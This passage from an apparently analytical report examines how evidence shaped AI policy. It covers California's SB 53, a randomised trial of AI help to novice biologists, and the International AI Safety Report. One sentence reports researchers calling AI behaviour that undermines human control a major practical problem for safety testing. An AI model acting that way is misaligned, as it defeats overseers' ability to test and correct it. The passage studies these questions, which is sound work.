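Newsom also chose the co-leads, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Li among the critics of the bill he had just vetoed. A supporter of SB 1047 could reasonably have wondered whether the governor wanted independent advice or support for his position. The recommendations offer some reassurance because they include outside checks on developers that many companies would not have welcomed.

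The report does not declare its authors' interests. It lists their academic and policy institutions "for identification purposes only". Six weeks later, four of them declared company ties in an article in *Science*. Li was at World Labs, an AI company, and Percy Liang was at Together AI and three other AI firms. Dawn Song had founded Oasis Labs and was also at Virtue AI, and Cuéllar was on the board of Inflection AI. The declarations do not show that these ties affected the group's recommendations, but legislators who read only the report could not have taken the ties into account. Casper and colleagues had made the same complaint four months earlier about a 2024 article that Li, Liang and Song also signed.

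The *Science* article expands that 2024 article. Eight of its 20 authors also wrote the report, including all three co-leads and both lead writers. Two more, Narayanan and Ion Stoica, reviewed the draft. The *Science* version added three authors, Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who were all members of the working group. The report cites the article as the basis for its approach to evidence. A legislator who saw the governor's advisers agree with an article in a leading scientific journal would largely have been hearing from the same people.

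### What entered SB 53

The California legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, with a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected the act to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

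The version of the law that CalMatters reproduces requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages the risks of its models. According to ZwillGen (2025), the developer must also update the framework every year and report its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The table compares the working group's main recommendations with both bills.

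| What the working group favoured | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety practices | Yes | Yes |
| Developers report serious incidents | Yes, to the Attorney General | Yes, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Outside checks on developers' claims | Yearly audit | No audit; developers describe any use of outside assessors |
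| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | No | No |
| Disclosure of how people use models after release | No | No |
| Thresholds that do not rely only on computing power or company size | Computing power and training cost | Computing power, plus revenue for the heaviest duties |

The working group had some documented influence on the act. The act's opening findings include praise for the group's principles and repeat several of them almost word for word. In July 2025, Wiener described his amended bill as based on the group's recommendations. The timing is also consistent with this influence, because the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents entered the bill in the Assembly, after the group's final report.

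For particular provisions, though, the only evidence of the report's influence is that they resemble its recommendations, and the table gives a reason to doubt that influence. Every recommendation that SB 53 fully adopted had already been in SB 1047, a bill by the same senator that predated the working group. Three advocacy organisations also sponsored SB 53 and presumably had views on its contents. Wiener may have used the report mainly to persuade the governor to accept provisions that Wiener had wanted all along. That would still be regulatory use, and perhaps an important one, since Newsom might otherwise have vetoed a second bill, but it would mean that the report helped the bill become law more than it shaped the provisions.

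The group's advice seems to have had the least effect where it departed from SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues called outside assessment "essential", but SB 53 dropped the audit. SB 53 also lacks the "safe harbor" they asked for, which would legally protect researchers who test models in good faith. They wanted this protection because developers' terms of service often forbid such testing.

The group also advised against thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, and against relying on computing power alone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law applies to developers of "high-compute" models and defines a separate class of large developers. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 computing operations in training, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The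 law does direct a state agency to review these definitions every year, which matches the group's advice that thresholds should be easy to change.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. He later signed SB 53, which has the same limits. The more obvious difference between the bills is that SB 53 requires less of developers: it has no yearly audit, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Better evidence may have helped change the governor's mind, but the second bill was also much easier to accept.

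### The case for better evidence first

The sharpest statement of the demand for evidence is in the 2024 article. Casper and colleagues quote its position that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy, which presumably means policy that is costly or hard to reverse, such as a ban on releasing certain models.

The *Science* version, published in July 2025, omits that sentence and says more about how to get evidence. It begins with the question of what counts as evidence. Health officials usually want randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. AI policy has no settled convention, so a legislator who asks for evidence and a researcher who supplies it may have different things in mind.

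The paper recommends concentrating on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing technology such as search engines. Suppose that 4 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine and 6 in 100 could do so with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk would be 2 in 100. A test that showed only that the chatbot answers dangerous questions correctly would not measure this, because a search engine might provide the same answers. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advised California's policymakers to centre their decisions on marginal risk.

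Marginal risk is a sensible idea, but it depends on the baseline. If each new model raised the novices' success by 2 in 100, and regulators compared each one only with the model before it, they would find a small increase every time, even though the total after five models would be 10 in 100 above the search engine. Comparing every model with search engines avoids this problem. Marginal risk can also become a reason to delay regulation indefinitely. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of future marginal risk will be speculative to some degree.

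The *Science* paper also calls for better ways to certify and synthesise evidence. Certification means deciding whether a piece of evidence is credible. Medicine has a formal grading system for this, and many fields use peer review as a rough substitute. Synthesis means weighing studies that may conflict. According to the paper, both are at an early stage in AI, and governments should help experts reach consensus through a process that seems legitimate to the expert community and credible to everyone else. This idea of legitimacy is narrower than Cash and colleagues', since it doesn't cover whether people outside the expert community got a hearing.

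Finally, they argue that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what to do if certain evidence appears. For example, two legislators who disagree about whether AI will ever help novices make a pathogen might still agree that developers must restrict access if a trial shows that it helps them a lot.

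### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential, but they argue that the evidence now available is a biased sample, so a government that acts only on that evidence will systematically neglect some dangers.

One source of bias is selective disclosure. Companies decide which failures to describe in public, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat, and they also have a reason to avoid documenting some failures internally. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. Because companies don't have to create such records, one that follows this advice will have fewer for a regulator to find.

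Another source is that some harms are easier to measure than others. It is fairly easy to check whether a chatbot makes openly hostile statements about an ethnic group, and to train it not to. Models trained this way still show subtler prejudice in the words and ideas they associate with different people, which is harder to detect. Casper and colleagues also cite a review by Ren and colleagues (2024), which found that many tests meant to measure a model's safety mostly tracked how capable it was. A regulator could therefore have many test results and still know little about how dangerous a model is.

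A record of past safety can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Regulating only after a first accident also fails to protect the people harmed in that accident.

They conclude that a government may never get proof of a danger if it waits for that proof before requiring developers to share information. Regulators need records, test results and access to establish whether a danger is real, but developers control all of these and have no duty to share them.

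Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They list 15 process rules and institutions, including outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the United States had only one fully in place, a government AI safety institute. SB 53 has since introduced several of the others in California.

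A simple calculation explains why the two kinds of rule might need different standards of proof. A rule is worth having if

probability that the danger is real × loss the rule would prevent > cost of the rule

Suppose a reporting rule costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million if the danger is real. The rule is worth having if the probability that the danger is real is above 5 percent. A ban that costs $600 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion is worth having only if that probability is above 60 percent. The reporting rule may also help officials estimate the probability before they decide on the ban.

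### Objections, and how far the two sides agree

The calculation works only if people can estimate its terms. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote as critics of speculative regulation, say there is no past data for calibrating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI. Anyone who assumes a large enough loss can also justify almost any rule at almost any probability, including rules that would do no good. The international assessment on which the working group relied describes this as a dilemma, because measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared.

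Casper and colleagues consider two objections to their own proposals. The first is that process rules burden developers. They reply that the burden is lighter than that of substantive rules and that leading companies have already promised to do much of what the process rules would require. The second objection is that information will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people. The second reply is strong, because the chance that information might persuade legislators is a poor reason to keep it from them.

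The first reply is less complete. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", but Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a federal system for mandatory cyber incident reporting would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think its benefits probably far exceed that cost. They also list possible conflicts with privacy, security, trade secrets and the constitutional protection of speech, most of which they believe careful design can avoid.

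Process rules can also fail to produce the evidence that justifies them. The working group describes an earlier AI law in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and many reported nothing. Doctors and drug companies under-report bad reactions even where the law requires reports. A California developer could likewise publish a framework full of general statements, and officials might have more documents without knowing much more. Some people who commented on the draft doubted that the state had enough technical staff to use what it received. SB 53 doesn't require outside checks, so these problems seriously weaken the argument that disclosure leads to better decisions.

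In practice, both sides favour incident reports, disclosure of safety practices and risk assessments by outsiders. Both use tobacco as a warning that calls for more research can be a delaying tactic. The *Science* paper cites Casper and colleagues on how people have misused evidence-based policy, and the working group cites both papers in support of rules that generate evidence. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Song for discussions. The two sides also differ little on computing power. Casper and colleagues defend it as perhaps the only workable threshold until governments can test models well, and the working group would accept it as a first filter.

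They still disagree about what happens when a politician repeats their advice. Casper and colleagues fear that a demand for high standards of evidence will delay modest measures too, even when the people making it carefully limit it to drastic ones. California's experience partly supports them. SB 1047 combined substantive rules with process rules, and Newsom blocked both when he vetoed the bill for lack of evidence. The process rules that SB 53 revived took effect a year later than they could have. SB 53 also left out the audit requirement, which would have produced evidence from outside the companies. But the year also brought new test results and a bill that the governor would sign. Whether that was worth the delay depends partly on what SB 1047's audits would have found.

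## A randomised trial of AI help in the biology laboratory

Some of the evidence that reached California in 2025 came from developers who said their models might soon help novices make biological weapons. These developers relied heavily on written tests, on which AI models had begun to beat biologists. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and practical judgement, which a beginner may not be able to learn from a chatbot.

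*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial, the design medical researchers use to test new drugs, of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory biology. The researchers call it the largest and longest trial of its kind. By the time they published the results, developers had released newer models than those tested.

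### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each of them four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then assigned them at random to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The 77 in the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

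Participants worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began, and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group, so they could not choose a measure to suit the results. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the laboratory work had ended, but before they knew the groups.

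Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI improved performance on this task, which slightly overstates the evidence. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it only among the 128 who attended regularly. They also tested several tasks without correcting for the increased chance of a false positive. However, the AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner and got further through nearly every step the researchers tracked.

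Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### What nine completions can show

Nine completions are very few. Two more in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8 percent, above the 6.6 percent rate in the group without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut completion to under 2 percent or raised it to about 17 percent.

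Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent power, assuming that about 19 percent of people would finish without AI and 40 percent with it. Far fewer finished, and a trial provides little information about the difference between two groups when nearly everyone in both fails. They calculate that they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled the odds. By their planning method, they would have needed about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

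The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, a post-hoc analysis that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (This interval has the same upper limit as the earlier one by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86 percent.

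The best guess is therefore that AI helped modestly. It probably didn't triple anyone's chances, and it may not have helped at all. An official could reasonably conclude that chatbots had not made novices competent at this work by mid-2025. The official would still not know whether chatbots had increased the number of capable people by half, which could matter a good deal if many people tried.

The trial also left out much of what a real attempt would involve. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately, not as steps in a single project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case.

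Novices gained much more from AI on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, found that AI raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself became about three and a half times as high. A legislator who saw only one of the two papers could be worried or reassured, depending on which one it was. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an academic review, cites both and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

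### Who paid, and who had a say

The trial's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers; Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that weighed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations. Some of these developers presumably also arranged access to models without filters, which ordinary customers don't get.

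The companies paid for part of the trial, helped to plan it, and had a representative on the board that cleared it for publication. Their involvement gives little reason to doubt the numbers, because the assessors did not know which group each sample came from, the analysis followed a registered plan, and the code is public. The main result also went against the researchers' planning assumption that AI would roughly double the completion rate.

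It isn't clear which result the companies would have wanted. A large effect would have strengthened the case for regulating them, but a small one makes the safeguards they had already adopted look less necessary.

The trial's legitimacy is more open to doubt, because registering a plan doesn't address who chose the research question. The researchers tested novices rather than trained biologists, who might get more help from the same models. The board had good reason to review the paper, since some findings in biology are dangerous to publish, but outsiders can't know what it would have done with a more alarming result.

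### Results for last year's models

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR that it took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got access to one of them, GPT-5, about two weeks before the trial ended.

Hong and colleagues published their paper on 18 February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. California had passed SB 53 five months earlier. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which governments use as a summary of the science, had also come out, so it could not have drawn on the published paper.

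Late results can still change minds when they differ from what experts expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people who did not yet know the outcome: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish. The virologists, whom a legislator might have consulted first, were the least accurate, predicting 40 percent.

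Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not account for the whole change. The surveys of environmental decision-makers lacked this before-and-after measurement, though the respondents here were forecasters and specialists, not officials.

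The interpretation of the trial has also changed. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which re-examined participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one task that begins with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could work, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was up to 41 percent rather than 21 percent.

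Many of the failures may have come from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that a new trial might show a bigger effect. But the 29 may have been the more capable participants, so we can't infer from the 41 percent how the rest would have done with better advice. The reanalysis is also not wholly independent. It came from RAND, a research organisation, and SecureBio, a non-profit that also tests models for OpenAI, and staff of both had helped with the original trial.

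No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have reported results by early November. The developer Reflection states in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Meanwhile, it ran a small written trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either its Beam model or Kimi K3, another company's model. The Beam group scored lower, but because both groups used AI, the trial can't show how much AI helps beyond internet access alone.

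The results from the group without AI should stay relevant longer than the rest of Active Site's trial. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could finish with the internet alone, and a new model doesn't change the number who did.

### Classification as a precaution

Developers decide much faster. In July 2025, while Active Site's participants were still in the laboratory, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI defines a High model as one that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. It wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this but had chosen to be cautious. It repeated the wording for GPT-5 in August.

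The tests behind such decisions can be finished by the time the model is ready. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the tests for GPT-5. They were mostly sets of questions. SecureBio ran some of them, and one set is unpublished. Trials with people were rarer, and according to the institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to report one. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes this trial as one of the tests behind the safeguards the company added in May 2025.

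In 2026 Anthropic assessed its models against a higher threshold, CB-2. *CB Threat Models* explains that a model would have to perform like a world-leading expert or a top research team to cross it. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview did not, because the model over-complicated its designs and could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones. In a trial where people used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, expert graders found no plan that both owed a lot to the model and could credibly succeed. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that this model did not exceed the capabilities of the company's most capable model. This comparison is a quick way to assess a new model, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over.

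| | Active Site's trial | OpenAI's "High" classification | Anthropic's CB-2 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Six months after the laboratory work | With the model | With the model |
| Who decided what the evidence meant | A non-profit with industry funding and help | The developer | The developer |
| What it can support | A large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models is unlikely | Adding safeguards while the danger is uncertain | Not adding the safeguards for CB-2, if readers trust the developer's tests |

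OpenAI's "High" classification was precautionary. It meant that OpenAI couldn't exclude a danger, but a legislator may think the company had found one. The trial suggests that the written tests had overstated what novices could do with mid-2025 models. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to be careful, because nobody had the results in July 2025 and they don't rule out a moderate effect.

A developer's decision that its model has not crossed a threshold needs more outside checking than a decision to add safeguards the model may not need. Much of the burden of extra safeguards falls on the developer itself, and some falls on biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses, so officials can accept them without knowing much about the tests. A developer that decides its model is below the threshold saves itself trouble, and other people bear the risk if it is wrong. Anthropic's 2026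 judgements are of this second kind, and Active Site's trial can't check them, because it tested novices and CB-2 concerns expertise. Government testers have had some part in Anthropic's work on advanced biological risks. The company's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists an exercise with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

Righetti proposes that developers keep using quick tests at each release while researchers run a trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. He also wants companies to build safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, since good ones take months to develop. He admits that the plan works only if a company can still tighten the safeguards after release. Once a developer has let people download a model and run it on their own computers, it can't take the model back when the trial results arrive.

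## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

A single study can give officials a partial picture, as either of the two 2026 papers on novices and biology would have done alone. One remedy is for a group of experts to read all the studies and report what they show together. The best-known such group in AI writes the International AI Safety Report, which covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel. Such groups mostly interpret other people's research, so their influence depends on whether governments find that interpretation credible, salient and legitimate.

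### Who writes the report and who can change it

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how this second edition was written and reviewed. More than 30 people wrote it, most of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, about 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and an Expert Advisory Panel. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the abstract, 29 countries, including China, India,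 Kenya and Saudi Arabia, each nominated one member of the panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD.

The report gains credibility from its writers' standing and the reviews, and legitimacy from the number of countries and organisations the writers consulted. To make the report salient, the writers end its chapters on particular risks with the choices that policymakers face, though they recommend no policies.

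No reviewer can insist on a change, so neither a government nor a developer can remove a sentence it dislikes. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers adopted comments where they thought it appropriate. The writers jointly had full discretion over the content, and Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for it, which presumably means he settles any dispute the others can't. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) adds that the writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and can record dissenting views if attempts at agreement fail.

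Britain has more influence over the report than other countries do. It commissioned the report, and part of the secretariat works at its AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. The report's writers cite the institute's results. The UK government (2025) said that it would provide the secretariat only until countries agreed on a long-term international home, but the institute was still filling that role a year later. Ali called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report" in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. The government did not control the text, but other readers may well think it did.

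The report lists its contributors' affiliations, which helps readers judge conflicts of interest. It also puts an asterisk beside every reference published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half its authors at one. The asterisks are a useful warning, but they miss some connections. A paper with exactly half its authors at a developer gets no asterisk, nor does a university study that a developer paid for. A web page by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has none either, presumably because the association isn't a for-profit company.

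### From the first edition to the second

The biggest change between the two editions was in scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as catastrophic risks. The 2026 edition focused on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept some social questions, such as jobs and people's reliance on AI companions, but left most of the other subjects to bodies such as the UN panel. It argues that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest.

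The narrower scope probably made the report more salient to officials who deal with frontier developers, but may have reduced its legitimacy with everyone else. According to the UK government's summary, participants at Bletchley Park already disagreed about which risks should come first, and some suggested that wider social effects might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Someone who held that view could accept every finding in the 2026 edition and still think it focused on the wrong risks.

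The writers also added material that officials can use in planning. The Forecasting Research Institute helped them with forecasts, and the OECD supplied four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to faster progress. The sections on particular risks now list gaps in the evidence, so legislators can see where a confident claim would have little support.

An annual report dates quickly, so the team published short "key updates" between the two editions, the second in November 2025. The 2026 edition came out on 3 February and covers research published before December 2025. By July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) had reported in the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities, that new models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. They also called AI behaviour that undermines human control a major practical problem for safety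 testing. The February report had described such behaviour mostly as something researchers saw in laboratory experiments.

### How one disputed finding reached the summary

Whether AI helps novices make biological weapons is a good test of the report's method, because the evidence conflicts and AI developers produced much of it. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

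The writers cite three studies with reported results. RAND and OpenAI each published one in 2024, and these found no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant. The third was Anthropic's 2025 trial of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, in which the writers report that AI gave "substantial assistance". They warn that the earlier studies were small, may have used unrepresentative participants and are out of date.

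The first of these warnings also applies to Anthropic's trial, since its groups had at most 10 people, but the writers don't repeat it there. They also call the trial a "real-world uplift study", which could easily lead a legislator to think that novices worked in a laboratory, when the participants only wrote plans.

The report is more careful a few pages later. It says that controlled studies and new tests "suggest" AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, and that larger studies need to confirm this. The executive summary leaves out the size of the effect. It says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices, and that it remains hard to tell how much material barriers still hold people back.

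| Where in the report | What the writers say | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of uplift studies | AI gave substantial help in one trial; earlier studies found little or none | Two developers' studies and one by RAND |
| Update later in the same section | Studies suggest substantial help; larger ones must confirm it | Anthropic's trial, written tests |
| Executive summary | Developers couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices | Developers' statements about their own models |

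The summary's version is the easiest to defend, because nobody disputes that the companies made these decisions. It also depends most on developers. An official who reads only the summary learns what the companies concluded but very little about how they tested it.

Developer evidence matters much more to this question than to the section as a whole. Of the last 50 references that the section on biological and chemical risks introduces, only 8 have the asterisk and 15 are preprints. But two of the three uplift studies came from developers, as did every source for the chart comparing AI models with experts on written tests. The virology test on which OpenAI's o3 beat most experts has no asterisk. The International AI Safety Report gives some reasons for the shortage of independent work: uplift studies are expensive, researchers may break weapons treaties or security laws by running or publishing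 them, and developers sometimes withhold results they consider too sensitive.

The report expresses uncertainty in ordinary words, such as "mixed" and "substantial uncertainty", and gives no probability that AI helps. It mentions another uplift study, co-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet published its results. This was almost certainly Active Site's trial, which was the kind of larger study the report called for and came out 15 days later. Active Site's result and Anthropic's can both be right, because a chatbot may improve a written plan without making anyone better at laboratory work.

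### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control over its conclusions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the IPCC's procedures as a possible model for AI. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors from the nominees by expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

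| | International AI Safety Report | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Whom governments nominate | Advisers | Candidates to be authors |
| Governments' power over the text | Comments that writers may ignore | Line-by-line editing of the summary, subject to the scientists' veto |
| How authors express uncertainty | Mostly ordinary words | Standard terms tied to probability ranges |
| Conflicts of interest | Listed affiliations, marks on industry references | Declarations at the start, under a published policy |
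| Main reports | Two full editions in just over a year | Six in 37 years |

Approval makes it harder for a government to dispute the science later. Once governments have endorsed the climate summary, they are not supposed to reopen its contents in the UN climate negotiations. This gives the summary what Bommasani, quoting earlier research, calls a "perceived binding force". Two countries can then argue about who should cut emissions without first arguing about whether the planet is warming. The AI report has no such force, so a government can send a nominee, publish a supportive foreword and still reject any finding when a treaty or a bill depends on it.

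The procedure also has drawbacks. The scientists' veto protects them from having to sign a false statement, but it does less to stop true statements from being left out. Bommasani also reports a criticism that the search for agreement favours expected outcomes, which people can estimate numerically, over extreme ones. This would matter a lot for AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts think human extinction from AI is plausible while others find it implausible. Governments that had to approve that passage might well settle for blander wording, especially those with large AI companies to protect.

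Approval also takes time. The climate panel can spend several years on a report because the physics of warming doesn't change much while it works. If diplomats spent even six extra months negotiating an AI summary, it would describe models that developers had already replaced.

### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI falls between these two arrangements. Under the resolution that created it in August 2025, the UN Secretary-General proposes 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them, but they serve in a personal capacity. This gives every UN member a say in who writes its reports, which the AI Safety Report has never done, but it also means that governments decide by vote whose judgement counts as expert.

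Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) offered one way to limit governments' control over the text. Expert working groups would publish reports twice a year, plus extra reports on urgent topics, and each group would release its drafts as soon as it had approved them. A committee of experts would write an annual report in time for the UN's Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI. A separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. The initiative presented this arrangement as a balance between scientific independence and political legitimacy.

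Footnotes would let an objector record its disagreement without weakening the main text or delaying publication. They would commit governments to the findings less firmly than line-by-line approval would, since a government that had added a footnote could point to it whenever the finding became inconvenient.

The panel's work also affects the legitimacy of the AI Safety Report, which narrowed its scope partly because its writers expected others to cover human rights, fairness and privacy. If the panel does little on those subjects, neither the panel nor the report will have covered them properly. Bommasani wrote in late 2025 that the panel's exact function was still unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September might jeopardize its role.

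### Which governments use the report, and one that is missing

Several governments have publicly supported the AI Safety Report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and India planned to present it at the AI summit it hosted that month. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the report's findings and names the Australians who contributed. This support shows that officials know about the report and want to be associated with it, but it does not show that the report changed a decision.

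The report's clearest link to a law is to California's SB 53. The law endorses the principles of the governor's working group, which relied on the 2025 edition for its account of AI risks. Even here, the report's influence is hard to separate from that of the people involved. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the working group's report, had also helped write the 2025 edition of the international report. He and Scott Singer, another member of the working group, then helped write the 2026 edition.

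The United States is missing from the 2026 advisory panel. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Privitera and Besiroglu, 2024) listed a nominee from the US Department of Commerce. The panel still had 30 countries in the second key update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), but three months later it had 29. The American government had already become cooler towards AI safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

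The United States' absence from the panel weakens the report where it could matter most, because most of the leading frontier developers are based there. It doesn't prove that American officials reject the findings, and many of the report's writers work at American universities. The absence also shows how little a government commits to by nominating someone to the panel. Bommasani described the 2025 edition as having "the endorsement of 30 nations", and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* described the new edition as "backed by" the panel. But the nominees had only given technical comments, so a country could leave without having to say which finding it disagreed with.

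### Criticisms and replies

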